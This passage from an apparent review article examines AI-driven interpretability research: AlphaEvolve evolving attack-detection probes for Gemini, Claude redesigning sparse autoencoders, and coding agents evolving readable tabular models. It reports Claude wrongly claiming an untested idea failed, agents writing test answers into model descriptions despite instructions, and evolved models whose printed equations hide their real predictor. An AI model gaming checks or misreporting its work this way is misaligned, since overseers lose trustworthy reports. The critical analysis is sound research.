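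A search that builds on its highest-scoring programs can also build on programs that scored well by luck. AutoML-Zero limited this by deleting the oldest programs regardless of their scores. In OpenEvolve's grid, a lucky program keeps its place until another program scores higher. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) found a similar problem in an evolutionary search over small code-writing systems. Scores from single runs fell by 5% to 7% when the team averaged five runs, and the best system after retesting did not come from the search with the highest single-run score.

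Kramár and colleagues responded by having the evaluator train each design from several random starting points. To decide whether reducing the noise further was worth the computation, they also experimented with a simple simulation of AlphaEvolve in which every new program had a random true improvement and a random measurement error.

Averaging over training runs doesn't remove luck in the choice of validation prompts, because every run uses the same ones. Only fresh test data can reveal this luck. Hu and Tang measured the problem in loops where a language model rewrote its own instructions and kept new versions that scored better. When the loop used 16 examples to choose between versions, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on new examples. With 256 examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

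There also has to be enough fresh data. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last versions on 64 unused examples removed the average bias from the reported improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. That would be far too imprecise to distinguish probes whose errors differ by a tenth of a point. A dispute about Claude's redesign of sparse autoencoders, described later, also centers on noise.

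### The work that people still did

Late in the run, the best programs began to include comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". The team suspects this came from one of its prompts, which asked for an idea nobody else would think of and added "Make it crazy with a capital C". The final program's operations are fairly ordinary, so its comments may not accurately describe what the code does.

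Building a reliable evaluator took more work. Kramár and colleagues describe a typical project as a cycle in which they designed the evaluator, ran a small search, and checked the results on measures the search was not optimizing. If those measures lagged behind the score, they looked for the cause before starting a larger search, which often exposed new computing bottlenecks. They call the overhead large. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports a similar experience among mathematicians and other experts who used AlphaEvolve. Over many months, they had to discover which scores and unstated constraints would guide the system toward valid solutions.

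The team recommends AlphaEvolve for safety problems that researchers can express as one number or a few numbers. It advises starting with short runs, tracking extra measures throughout, and making the evaluator as hard to exploit as possible. The disguised attacks show why the extra measures matter. The early program missed 42.28% of them, which would have been an obvious warning to anyone tracking that category during the run, even though the score was improving.

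With only one run, it is also unclear how much the evolutionary part of the search contributed. The team did not compare it with sampling 2,500 independent suggestions from the same language model, a method that Gideoni and colleagues found to be a strong alternative on some mathematical problems. Replacing an average with a maximum is a small edit, and a language model told about the trouble with long prompts might have suggested it within its first few attempts.

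### Whether a better detector is a better explanation

The search rewarded more accurate detection, not better explanations of how Gemini works. The evolved probe scores how likely a prompt is to be an attack, but this score doesn't explain how Gemini interprets the request or why it agrees or refuses to help.

A more accurate probe can be less informative about the model. If a linear probe works well, the information must be present in the activations in a simple form. The evolved probe has its own small network, gates and many heads, so it can compute more of the answer itself. As with any probe, its accuracy also doesn't show whether Gemini uses the information.

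Each head in a MultiMax probe takes the maximum over tokens, so its value comes from a single token and an engineer could look up the tokens that triggered an alarm. This is harder with an attention probe, which spreads its score over every token in the prompt. The final evolved program also uses individual tokens, but its gates and positive and negative weights make their contributions harder to interpret. The team did not test whether these tokens help people understand or correct the probe's mistakes.

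Comparing the designs also suggests that evidence of an attack remains visible in Gemini's activations on a few tokens, since a maximum over single tokens can detect an attack among a million tokens of other text. But people drew that conclusion from the experiments, and a search that returned only the winning program would not have provided it.

Some interpretability researchers now care less about this distinction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team says it moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks because it was disappointed with the progress. The team now prefers to measure its methods on practical tasks. By that standard, an accurate monitor that takes little compute is a success even if it doesn't explain anything.

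Pfau's stricter standard requires a method that uses a network's internals to outperform one that doesn't. The evolved probe had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was simply asked to classify the text of each prompt, so the probe's advantage is its lower cost. When the selected human-designed probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the combined error was lower than for either one alone, though the error bars were wide. In a comment on the DeepMind post, a co-author of the probe study recommends language models for most classification tasks, and probes mainly where cost matters or the model's own answers might be untrustworthy. Deception is one case where those answers might be untrustworthy, but the correct labels a search would need are much harder to obtain there.

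## Claude's redesign of sparse autoencoders on a synthetic benchmark

AlphaEvolve could score its probes against correct labels. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually have no such labels, because nobody knows which features a language model uses. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, David Chanin (2026) therefore used a synthetic benchmark whose features are known. Chanin told the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to redesign the SAE for this benchmark and left it running overnight. Within about two days, the best design detected the features about as accurately as classifiers trained on the right answers. It is still unclear whether the changes help with real language models.

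### A benchmark with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built the benchmark because tests on language models were too noisy to tell similar SAE designs apart, while earlier synthetic tests were small and differed from paper to paper. The standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction dᵢ in a space of 768 dimensions. For each artificial activation, a program picks the active features (34 on average), gives each a strength cᵢ, and adds them to a constant vector b:

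h = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b

The benchmark imitates several properties that probably make real activations hard to separate into features. The most common features are active in up to 40% of activations, and the rarest in about 1 in 2,000. Some features tend to appear together. In addition, 10,880 features are arranged in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is active and its siblings are not, much as "dog" implies "animal" and rules out "bird".

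The SAE learns only 4,096 features, called latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately gave it fewer latents than there are true features, because the same is presumably true of SAEs for language models.

The benchmark's F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the true feature that its direction most resembles. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that are correct, recall is the share of the feature's activations that the latent catches, and

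F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature is active on 120 inputs, and its latent is active on 90 of those inputs and on 10 others, precision is 0.9, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.82. The benchmark averages F1 over all latents. The other main score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. An MCC of 1 is a perfect match.

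The best existing design, the Matryoshka SAE, had an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. Logistic regression probes, trained on the correct labels, averaged an F1 of 0.974.

A search that optimized only F1 could inflate the score by filling the dictionary with copies of the features that are easiest to detect, because F1 allows several latents to match the same true feature. Those copies would lower MCC, which pairs each latent with a different feature, so the copies would be matched to features they don't resemble. Both scores rose in Chanin's experiment, so copying can't be the main explanation for the higher F1.

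### Research sprints

Chanin ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a server with a plugin that repeatedly prompted it to follow the instructions in a file called TASK.md. In each round, or "research sprint", Claude came up with an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor. Claude could read papers online, its own earlier reports and Chanin's repository of SAE experiments. Chanin steered it lightly by adding ideas to the file and removing others.

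F1 reached 0.95 by the first morning and 0.97 within another day. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin also trained a dictionary of 4,096 directions on the true feature strengths, which removed detection errors. Its MCC still reached only about 0.87, because a dictionary that is too small can lower its reconstruction error by tilting its directions toward features it has no room for. Claude's design therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap that a better encoder could be expected to close.

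The work started from the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several nested SAEs at once. For example, the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096 might each reconstruct the activation on their own. Training minimizes the sum of their errors, which pushes common, general features into the early latents. A rule called BatchTopK selects the active latents by keeping the highest scores across a batch of inputs, enough for an average of K per input.

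The final design made five changes:

| Change | Effect | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing K | Training starts with more active latents than the target and steadily reduces them | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Separated levels | The first 128 latents stop learning from the errors of the 512 and 2,048 levels, but still learn from those of the full SAE | An option in Chanin's code, which Chanin also hinted at |
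| LISTA encoder | The SAE corrects its first estimate of the latents | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| TERM loss | Badly reconstructed inputs count for more | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Sorting by frequency | The most active latents move to the front before the SAE computes its nested errors | Chanin's idea, Claude's code |

Only two of the five were Claude's own initiative, and Chanin calls one of them, the TERM loss, a very minor improvement. It replaces the average loss over a batch with

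(1/t) · ln(average of exp(t · ℓᵢ))

where ℓᵢ is the loss on input i. With t = 0.002, close to Claude's setting, an input with a loss of 300 gets about 1.5 times as much weight as one with a loss of 100. The paper that Claude took it from had used it to find rare concepts and hadn't suggested it for improving SAEs in general.

Decreasing K wasn't new to the field either. A commenter on the post pointed out that Llama Scope, an earlier collection of SAEs, had done the same, and Chanin notes that Anthropic recommends something similar for another type of SAE. Sorting by frequency lets a late latent that learns a common feature move to the front instead of having to unlearn it. Latents that are never active move to the back, where they have another chance to learn something.

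Claude also made mistakes. In one sprint, a bug kept the new code from being tested, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the bug and repeated the experiment only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running.

Claude also tended to keep building on the first things that worked, so Chanin had to nudge it toward different ideas. Chanin suspects that Claude's earlier reports narrowed its choices, and suggests hiding them or generating ideas in a separate session. Chanin compares Claude to a fast and extremely smart master's student who needs a little guidance.

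### The LISTA encoder

The change that most impressed Chanin was the LISTA encoder, which added a few percentage points. A standard SAE reads all its latents off the activation in a single pass. This is a shortcut for a harder problem, which Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, write (in slightly different notation) as finding the f that minimizes

½‖h − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁

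where D is the dictionary. These are the two terms of the basic SAE's training objective, but here the latents are worked out separately for each activation. A classical algorithm called ISTA solves the problem by repetition. It makes an estimate, compares the reconstruction with the input, adjusts the latents to reduce the difference, shrinks them all slightly toward zero, and starts again. LISTA, which dates from the 2010 paper that Claude found, trains a network to get a similar result in a few steps.

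The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that an ordinary SAE has the same form as LISTA with a single layer. Claude in effect added a second one:

z = W(h − d) + a,  f = BatchTopK(z)

r = h − d − Df

z′ = z + 0.3 · Wr,  f′ = BatchTopK(z′)

The first line is the usual SAE, with encoder W and biases a and d. The second computes the residual r, the part of the input that the reconstruction gets wrong. The third feeds the residual back through the same encoder, adds 30% of the result to the original scores, and chooses the active latents again.

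Suppose there are two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the encoder uses the same directions as the dictionary, and there are no biases. The input is (0.8, 0.6), so only the second feature is really present. But the first direction overlaps with it, and both latents become active:

| | False latent (1, 0) | True latent (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 0.8 | 1 |
| Encoded residual | −0.8 | −0.64 |
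| Score after a 30% correction | 0.56 | 0.808 |

The first reconstruction is 0.8 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 0.6). It overshoots the input by 0.8 in the first coordinate, so the residual is (−0.8, 0). The correction lowers the false latent's score by 30% and the true latent's by only 19%, so BatchTopK is now more likely to drop the false latent when it selects again.

In the benchmark, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbor averages only about 0.15, compared with 0.8 in this example. The trouble comes from many small overlaps adding up. With 34 active features of strength 4.5 and random directions, an inactive feature's first score varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Among 4,096 latents, five or six inactive ones would then score above 2.8, enough to compete with a weakly active feature.

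Claude and Chanin also tried more than three rounds of correction, a learned step size, and separate weights for each round. These versions explained more of the variance in the data but tracked the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had already found the same pattern in matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time based on what remains unexplained. When the features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better, but their F1 and MCC got worse. A more flexible encoder can apparently use the wrong latents to reproduce the noise.

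There may also be a bug in the code. In Chanin's published pseudo-code, a second round subtracts the new reconstruction from the old residual instead of from the input, so it counts the first estimate twice. In the example above, this would cut the true latent's score from 0.808 to 0.24, while the correct calculation gives 0.73. The single-round version is unaffected, but if the real code has the same error, the experiments with more rounds provide little evidence about whether repeated correction helps.

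### Leave-one-out refinement

Bart Bussmann, who helped to invent the Matryoshka SAE, replied to the post that a team of Claude agents had worked on the same benchmark two weeks earlier and reached an F1 of 0.989. Bussmann had used a ready-made system for running research agents. Its solution, leave-one-out refinement, leaves training alone and cleans up the active latents afterward. For each active latent i, it computes

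scoreᵢ = r · dᵢ + fᵢ‖dᵢ‖²

where r is the residual and dᵢ is now the latent's direction. This measures how much of the input would be left unexplained in that direction if latent i were switched off. The method keeps the latent if the score is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise.

In the two-latent example, the residual before any correction is (−0.8, 0). The false latent scores −0.8 + 0.8 = 0, because the true latent explains the whole input without it. The true latent scores −0.64 + 1 = 0.36, because the false one can't supply the second coordinate. With a threshold between 0 and 0.36, the method removes the false latent and leaves the true one at its original, correct strength of 1. On the benchmark, it removed about a third of the active latents.

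The two methods are closely related. If Claude's LISTA encoder made a full correction instead of a 30% one, the new scores in this example would also be 0 and 0.36. A score of 0.36 is much too low as a measure of strength, but Bussmann's version avoids this error because it uses the score only to decide whether to keep a latent.

An F1 of 0.989 is higher than the 0.974 of the logistic regression probes, so the probes are not the ceiling Chanin had described. Each probe uses only the activation along a single direction. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves for a similar kind of synthetic data that no such detector can be exactly right when features overlap. The evidence for one feature depends on which others are present, so a method that takes the other latents into account can do better.

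Bussmann hadn't tried the method on a language model either, although this should take fairly little compute because it needs no retraining. One difficulty is choosing the threshold. On the benchmark, the best value can be found using F1, but nobody can compute F1 for a real model. The 30% in Claude's encoder would be hard to choose for the same reason.

### Climbing the test

A researcher who worked on the Gemini probe study criticized the experiment in a comment on Chanin's post, mainly because Claude had optimized the same score that Chanin used to report the result, with no held-out test. The critic noted that luck had inflated AlphaEvolve's early progress on probes, and suspected that many gains from automated research are noise, since AI systems can try far more ideas than people. In another automated research project, by Andrej Karpathy, the last improvement came from changing the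 random seed.

Luck can't explain most of this gain, though. Claude raised F1 by 0.09, but when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each design from five random starting points, the scores for most designs varied too little to see on their graph. A small gain like the one from the TERM loss could still be luck. The benchmark can also generate unlimited new data, so an SAE doesn't need to memorize its examples.

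The bigger danger is that the design is overfitted to this one synthetic model. Every experiment used the same feature directions, frequencies and trees, and Chanin suspects that Claude adapted to them too closely. A held-out test on different synthetic models would show whether it did. Chanin planned to build a varied set of models, and a commenter suggested having another copy of Claude look for settings where the new design fails.

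Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed the benchmark as a minimum requirement. It assumes that every feature is a straight direction, which is the case SAEs are made for, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is much weaker evidence that a design will work on one, especially when a search has tuned the design to pass. The benchmark's ranking of several hand-made designs does match what researchers see on language models, but nobody developed those designs by optimizing the benchmark. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, have good latents and poor reconstruction in both places, and matching pursuit SAEs are the reverse.

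The critic also wrote that SAE researchers knew about "ancient dictionary learning algorithms" in 2024. The critic's own team had used FISTA, a faster relative of ISTA, and had suggested replacing an SAE's encoder after training. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) proved that a standard SAE encoder can't always find the right latents even when the problem is solvable, and examined when more sophisticated methods do better. Claude's recipe, with one partial correction inside a Matryoshka SAE, may well be new, but the idea behind it wasn't. Chanin had never heard of LISTA, and says that an expert in both fields would probably have found it an obvious thing to try.

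In reply, Chanin agreed that a lot of automated research will amount to optimizing for noise, probably including some of this study, and advised against assuming that the changes work on real models. But Chanin thought the approach worthwhile even if 90% of the results are noise, as long as the rest contain a real insight. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to identify the 10% worth keeping, and for SAEs on language models it takes a lot.

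### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin's attempts to confirm the results on language models were inconclusive. The LISTA encoder with a 30% correction seemed to break. With smaller corrections, Chanin couldn't distinguish any effect from noise. Chanin thinks sorting by frequency is "almost certainly" an improvement, but proving it would require training many more SAEs.

LISTA may have failed because the step is too large. If the encoder uses the dictionary's own directions and the same latents stay active, a correction multiplies the error along certain directions by 1 − 0.3λ, where λ is larger when the active latents overlap more. The error grows once λ exceeds 6.7. With 34 nearly random directions in 768 dimensions, λ should stay below 2. But if 50 active latents all had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with one another, λ would be about 6.9 along the direction they share. This is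 only a guess, and an encoder could learn to compensate.

The rest of the difficulty came from SAEBench, the test Chanin used, whose scores often conflicted. Evaluating a single change properly on it takes several training runs at several levels of sparsity and can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. On the synthetic benchmark, the same evaluation takes a few 20-minute runs.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later examined SAEBench and found two of its tests unreliable, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). The post had mentioned TPP rising while SCR fell as an example of conflicting results. Both tests switch off selected latents and measure whether the right information disappears. At one setting, SAEs scored worse on both tests the longer the SAEs were trained. On synthetic data, SCR at its standard setting ranked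 an SAE with perfect latents below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The other tests were better, but most were still too noisy to detect small changes. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several others, each seed produced a different winner. A research agent that optimized SAEBench directly would therefore spend much of its time pursuing differences caused by the random seed.

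No one seems to have published a test of Claude's five changes on a language model since. Results for related methods are mixed. Some researchers kept a trained SAE's dictionary fixed and replaced only the encoder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE with a compressed dictionary. On two language models, a step-by-step encoder largely made up for the weakness of this SAE's trained encoder, as measured by how well the language model still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations.

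But better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more meaningful latents. As Vafaii and colleagues summarize Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, extra rounds of ISTA improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK SAEs but barely changed how well their latents predicted concepts. In controlled experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used FISTA with a fixed SAE dictionary and still failed to recover the features, because the dictionary was wrong. Claude's method doesn't have quite the same limitation, because it trains the dictionary with the correction in place.

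The most encouraging evidence comes from Vafaii and colleagues, whose team included Chanin. Their method, BeFOND, has no trained encoder. It works out the latents for each input over several rounds, in which overlapping latents suppress one another, and updates the dictionary with a rule that helps it learn rare features faster. It had the best feature recovery on SynthSAEBench among the methods they compared. These are the results on the language model Gemma-2-2B, with about 524,000 latents:

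| Method | Accuracy of a probe using one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Google DeepMind's published SAE | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Repeated inference with a standard optimizer | 0.751 | 0.685 |

Both scores come from SAEBench, where causal editing means changing one fact without disturbing others. The two tests were among the most reliable in Chanin's audit, where rerunning them on the same SAE changed the results so little that differences as small as 0.004 were meaningful. BeFOND used 50 million words and word fragments of training data, compared with 8 billion for the published SAE.

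So an SAE that revises its estimates can do well on a real model. But the method in the last row of the table also revised its estimates over many rounds, and it did worse than the published SAE, which makes a single pass. BeFOND differs from that method in more than one way, so it isn't certain which part of BeFOND explains its better result, though the way it learns its dictionary is a likely candidate. Claude's redesign also changed several things about how the SAE learns its dictionary, and a fair test on language models would have to try the five changes separately as well as together.

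## Evolving models that a language model can read

A search can reward a program for how well a reader understands its output if a language model serves as the reader. *Agentic-imodels*, by Chandan Singh and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the National University of Singapore, describes such a search. Coding agents rewrote a predictive model, aiming for accurate predictions and a printed description from which a language model could work out what the predictive model would do.

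The project produces new interpretable models for tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) rather than explaining existing neural networks. An interpretable model is simple enough that its structure serves as the explanation, as with a short equation or a small decision tree. The project is still relevant here because the agents changed a procedure (the code that turns a table into a model and a description) and because the team had to score explanations automatically.

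Singh and colleagues expect AI agents to do most data analysis. They argue that existing tools suit people better than agents because the tools often produce charts. Language models can already use some of these tools. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) showed that language models can describe and debug generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve per feature.

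### The readability score

To test a candidate model, a program generates synthetic data from a known formula, fits the candidate to the data, and gives the candidate's printed description to a language model, usually GPT-4o, with a question. The language model cannot see the data or run the candidate. The readability score, which the paper calls agent interpretability, is the share of questions the language model answers correctly within a numerical tolerance.

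The paper's example uses ridge regression, a standard linear model that penalizes large coefficients. The data follow y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and a third feature, x₂, is irrelevant. The fitted model prints

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

One question asks for the prediction when x₀ = 2 and the other features are 0, which is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. GPT-4o answered three of four sample questions correctly but missed one that asks what value of x₀ gives a prediction of 8.50 when the other features are 0. The answer is (8.50 − 0.01) / 2.98, or about 2.85. Singh and colleagues attribute the error to the format. The equation contains the necessary information, but the reader has to rearrange it, whereas a decision tree lists its possible predictions.

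A simpler explanation may be an error in the test. The paper gives 2.18 as the correct value of x₀, but the printed equation gives only 6.51 at that value. The numbers would roughly agree if x₁ were 1 instead of 0. If the actual test contains the same error, GPT-4o could have been marked wrong for doing the algebra correctly. Models passed this test only 25% of the time, compared with 64% for similar inverse questions in the held-out set.

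The team wrote 200 tests in six categories, such as ranking features, predicting outputs and tracing nonlinear functions. The coding agents worked with 43 development tests, and the team held out the other 157. The paper describes the split as random, but each category has 26 or 27 held-out tests and between 2 and 17 development tests, so the team probably wrote the two sets separately. If so, the held-out set is a better check, because its questions differ more from those the agents worked with.

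Harder held-out tests don't always have lower pass rates. Models passed 29% of the tests that required a prediction from two to four features, and 90% of those with seven to nine features, all active. The score therefore probably depends on the tolerances and the particular questions as well as the printed text.

### 467 evolved models

Two coding agents generated the models: Claude Code, running Opus 4.6 or 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.3. In each round, the agent edited a single file, ran the accuracy and readability tests, and recorded the idea and its scores in a log that it could consult later. The prompt told it to build models from basic parts instead of tuning known ones. Nine runs, with different levels of reasoning effort and small changes to the prompt, produced 467 working models.

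Singh and colleagues compared these with 16 standard models on 65 datasets. For each dataset, they ranked all 483 models from lowest to highest prediction error, then averaged each model's ranks and divided by 483, so lower is better. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, had a rank of 0.16 and a readability of 0.17. HingeEBM, which Claude Code evolved, had a rank of 0.19 and a readability of 0.71. Ordinary linear regression had a readability of 0.69, but the most readable standard models predicted worse, with ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. By these measures, HingeEBM predicts almost as well as TabPFN and is about as readable as linear regression.

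A rank doesn't show how large the errors are, though. If many evolved models are nearly identical, a tiny improvement can move a model past dozens of others. The 65 datasets also include repeats, and one about computer activity appears three times.

The agents used the scores on these datasets to guide the search, so the team also tested the models from one run on 16 new datasets. The models' ranks on the old and new datasets correlated at 0.78, and evolved models still offered the best combinations of accuracy and readability.

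### Printed answers and lucky guesses

The prompt instructed the agents not to simply write out the answers to the readability tests, but the descriptions of some evolved models contained them anyway. For example, a description could list the model's prediction at the exact point used in a development test. Singh and colleagues noticed that some models, mostly from the Codex run with the highest reasoning effort, scored much better on the development tests than on the held-out ones. They then read the descriptions and found the answers there.

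After the team excluded the suspicious models, the development and held-out scores of the remaining 228 correlated at 0.65. This correlation overstates the agreement across all the models, because the excluded models had the scores that disagreed most. Even without them, development scores account for only about 42% of the variation in held-out scores.

Singh and colleagues suggest hiding the questions so that an agent receives only its scores. This would prevent copying, although an agent could still learn which kinds of text score well.

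The team also appears to have used held-out scores to pick the ten models it highlighted and released as a package, which biases those scores slightly upward. With 157 questions and a pass rate of about 70%, the standard error from chance alone is nearly 4 points. HingeEBM leads linear regression by about three questions, or roughly 2 points.

Guessing also inflated the scores, because GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly when the text didn't contain the information needed. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer in those cases. When it replaced GPT-4o as the reader, the score for gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, fell from 0.53 to 0.15, and TabPFN's score fell to about zero. HingeEBM scored 0.50 with GPT-5.4. The two readers still mostly agreed about which models were more readable, with a correlation of 0.83. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lenient than GPT-4o, and its scores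 correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.85.

The team then ran a new search with GPT-5.4 as the reader from the start. The most readable of the 87 evolved models, WinsorElasticNet, scored 0.73 for readability, compared with 0.69 for linear regression, a difference of about six questions. WinsorElasticNet is itself a linear model and had the same accuracy rank as ordinary linear regression. Other evolved models predicted a little better and were about as readable as linear regression. The search found much less room for improvement with GPT-5.4, which guesses less than the earlier reader.

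### The equation on display and the model underneath

HingeEBM prints an equation that differs from the model it uses to make predictions. The model first fits a set of hinges, functions of the form max(0, x − t) that stay at zero until x reaches t and then rise in a straight line. If enough of a pattern remains in the errors, it also fits an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of GAM, and adds the EBM's output to the prediction. The printed equation leaves out the EBM and replaces each hinge with a straight line.

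Singh and colleagues demonstrate this on data in which x₂ has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it. That is the same as 0.3x₂ + 1.2 · max(0, x₂), and removing the bend turns it into 1.5x₂. HingeEBM printed

y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

With x₀ and x₁ at zero, the printed equation compares with the true function as follows:

| x₂ | True value | Printed equation |
|---|---|---|
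| 2 | 3.0 | 2.95 |
| −2 | −0.6 | −3.19 |

The paper says the hidden EBM captures the bend, so the model's prediction at −2 should be close to −0.6. Anyone who relied on the equation would be off by about 2.6. The paper calls the printed slope the average effect of x₂, but it is roughly the slope above zero, and the average of the two slopes is 0.9. The description also begins with "Ridge Regression", although HingeEBM is not a ridge regression.

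Several of the ten highlighted models have a similar split, and the table shows seven. For the other three, either the description is simplified in milder ways or the paper gives too little detail about how the model works to classify it.

| Model | What it prints | Hidden predictor | Rank | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | Linear equation | Hinges and an EBM | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| DualPathSparseSymbolic | Short equation | Blend of tree ensembles and ridge regression | 0.29 | 0.71 |
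| HybridGAM | GAM | Random forest that corrects the GAM | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | Short equation | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | Equation | None described | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS | Linear equation | None described | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| TinyDTDepth2 | Four-leaf decision tree | None described | 0.59 | 0.71 |

All four models with a hidden predictor are more accurate than the three without one. SparseSignedBasisPursuit still has a better rank and a higher readability score than the most readable standard models, so the search found some real improvement, though it is much smaller than it appears from HingeEBM's numbers.

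The evaluator does not detect the mismatch because it measures readability on synthetic data and accuracy on the 65 benchmark datasets. When the synthetic data follow a straight line, HingeEBM barely needs its EBM, and the printed equation is accurate. The EBM can improve predictions on more complicated data, but the readability tests do not cover the models fitted to those data. Some readability tests also take the correct answer from the formula behind the data instead of from the fitted model, so a description can pass without matching the model's predictions. HingeEBM's rank of 0.19 therefore describes the full model's predictions, while its readability of 0.71 mostly reflects an equation that would predict less well.

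The split may go further in two of the models. The paper says DualPathSparseSymbolic uses its blend for "batch prediction" and a "single-row" equation for display, and it describes TeacherStudentRuleSpline similarly. If the code switches methods according to the number of rows, the same input could get one prediction alone and another in a group. The paper doesn't say whether this happens.

Singh and colleagues present the separate display as a design pattern, not as reward hacking, and find some version of it in eight of the ten models. A simplified description can be reasonable. SmartAdditive, for example, prints a feature's learned curve as a straight line if the line explains more than 90% of the curve's variation, and as a table otherwise. But a later variant lowered this threshold to 70%. Hidden predictors also appeared independently in different runs, which suggests that the scoring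 encourages them.

*Representable but Unlearned* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it describes the fixed predictor from which it was computed. HingeEBM's equation is not faithful wherever the bends or the hidden EBM matter. It may still be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) attributes this distinction between plausibility and faithfulness to Jacovi and Goldberg. Researchers often recommend interpretable models because they have no separate explanation that could be wrong. The search reintroduced this problem by producing a model whose users read a summary instead of the model itself.

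Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, avoid the mismatch by running exactly the rules that they show. Their system, CLIPPER, has a language model write one rule at a time as a short Python function. Each rule r returns 1 if it applies to an example and 0 if it doesn't, and the classifier predicts the sign of

F(x) = b + Σ αᵣ · r(x)

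where b is a constant and αᵣ is the rule's weight. The weight is about ½ ln(p/q), where p and q are the shares of positive and negative examples that the rule covers, with harder examples counting for more. A rule that covers 30% and 5% gets a weight of about 0.9. The median classifier has between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the setup. With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for a conventional rule search that had the same limited samples. CLIPPER discovers models rather than methods, since its recipe stays fixed, but the same principle could work in a search for methods.

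An evaluator could enforce that principle by translating each printed description into code and measuring the code's accuracy. It could also allow approximate descriptions but penalize the average difference between their predictions and the model's. Both tests would have to use the benchmark datasets, where the hidden predictors matter.

### Gains in data analysis

An unfaithful summary might still help an agent reach the right conclusion. Singh and colleagues tested this on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and a reference analysis by experts. Four agents analyzed every dataset with standard tools, and again with the package of ten evolved models. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity.

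| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

The paper reports that every agent improved on all 13 datasets, but its detailed results show one small drop, from 7.9 to 7.7, for Copilot with Sonnet.

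The prompt for the evolved models pointed the agents to a particular package, and that alone might have helped, regardless of what the package contained. The team repeated the experiment with prompts that pointed to imodels or interpretML, two packages of human-designed interpretable models. The paper reports changes between −2.4% and +3.4% for these controls, so simply recommending a package doesn't explain the large gains.

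The controls don't separate the effect of the evolved models from the effect of their packaging. The agents also received a guide to using the ten models, and a clear guide may have improved their analyses. On a dataset about mortgages, Copilot with Gemini improved from 4.6 to 8.6, and the paper credits HingeEBM's printed coefficients with revealing a small effect of gender. But any linear regression prints coefficients. A better control would package ordinary linear regression with the same kind of guide and the same style of output.

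GPT-4o was also the reader in most of the searches, so its preferences could have influenced both the design of the tools and the final scores. Singh and colleagues point out that the expert analyses make judging easier. However, the analyses don't help a judge notice when a coefficient misdescribes the model behind it. A completeness score may also reward an analysis just for reporting more coefficients.

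Singh and colleagues also cite a strong correlation between held-out readability and downstream performance as a reason to trust the score. The BLADE experiment can't support this, because the agents received all ten models together. Testing the models one at a time would show whether the more readable ones help more.

### Readability for people

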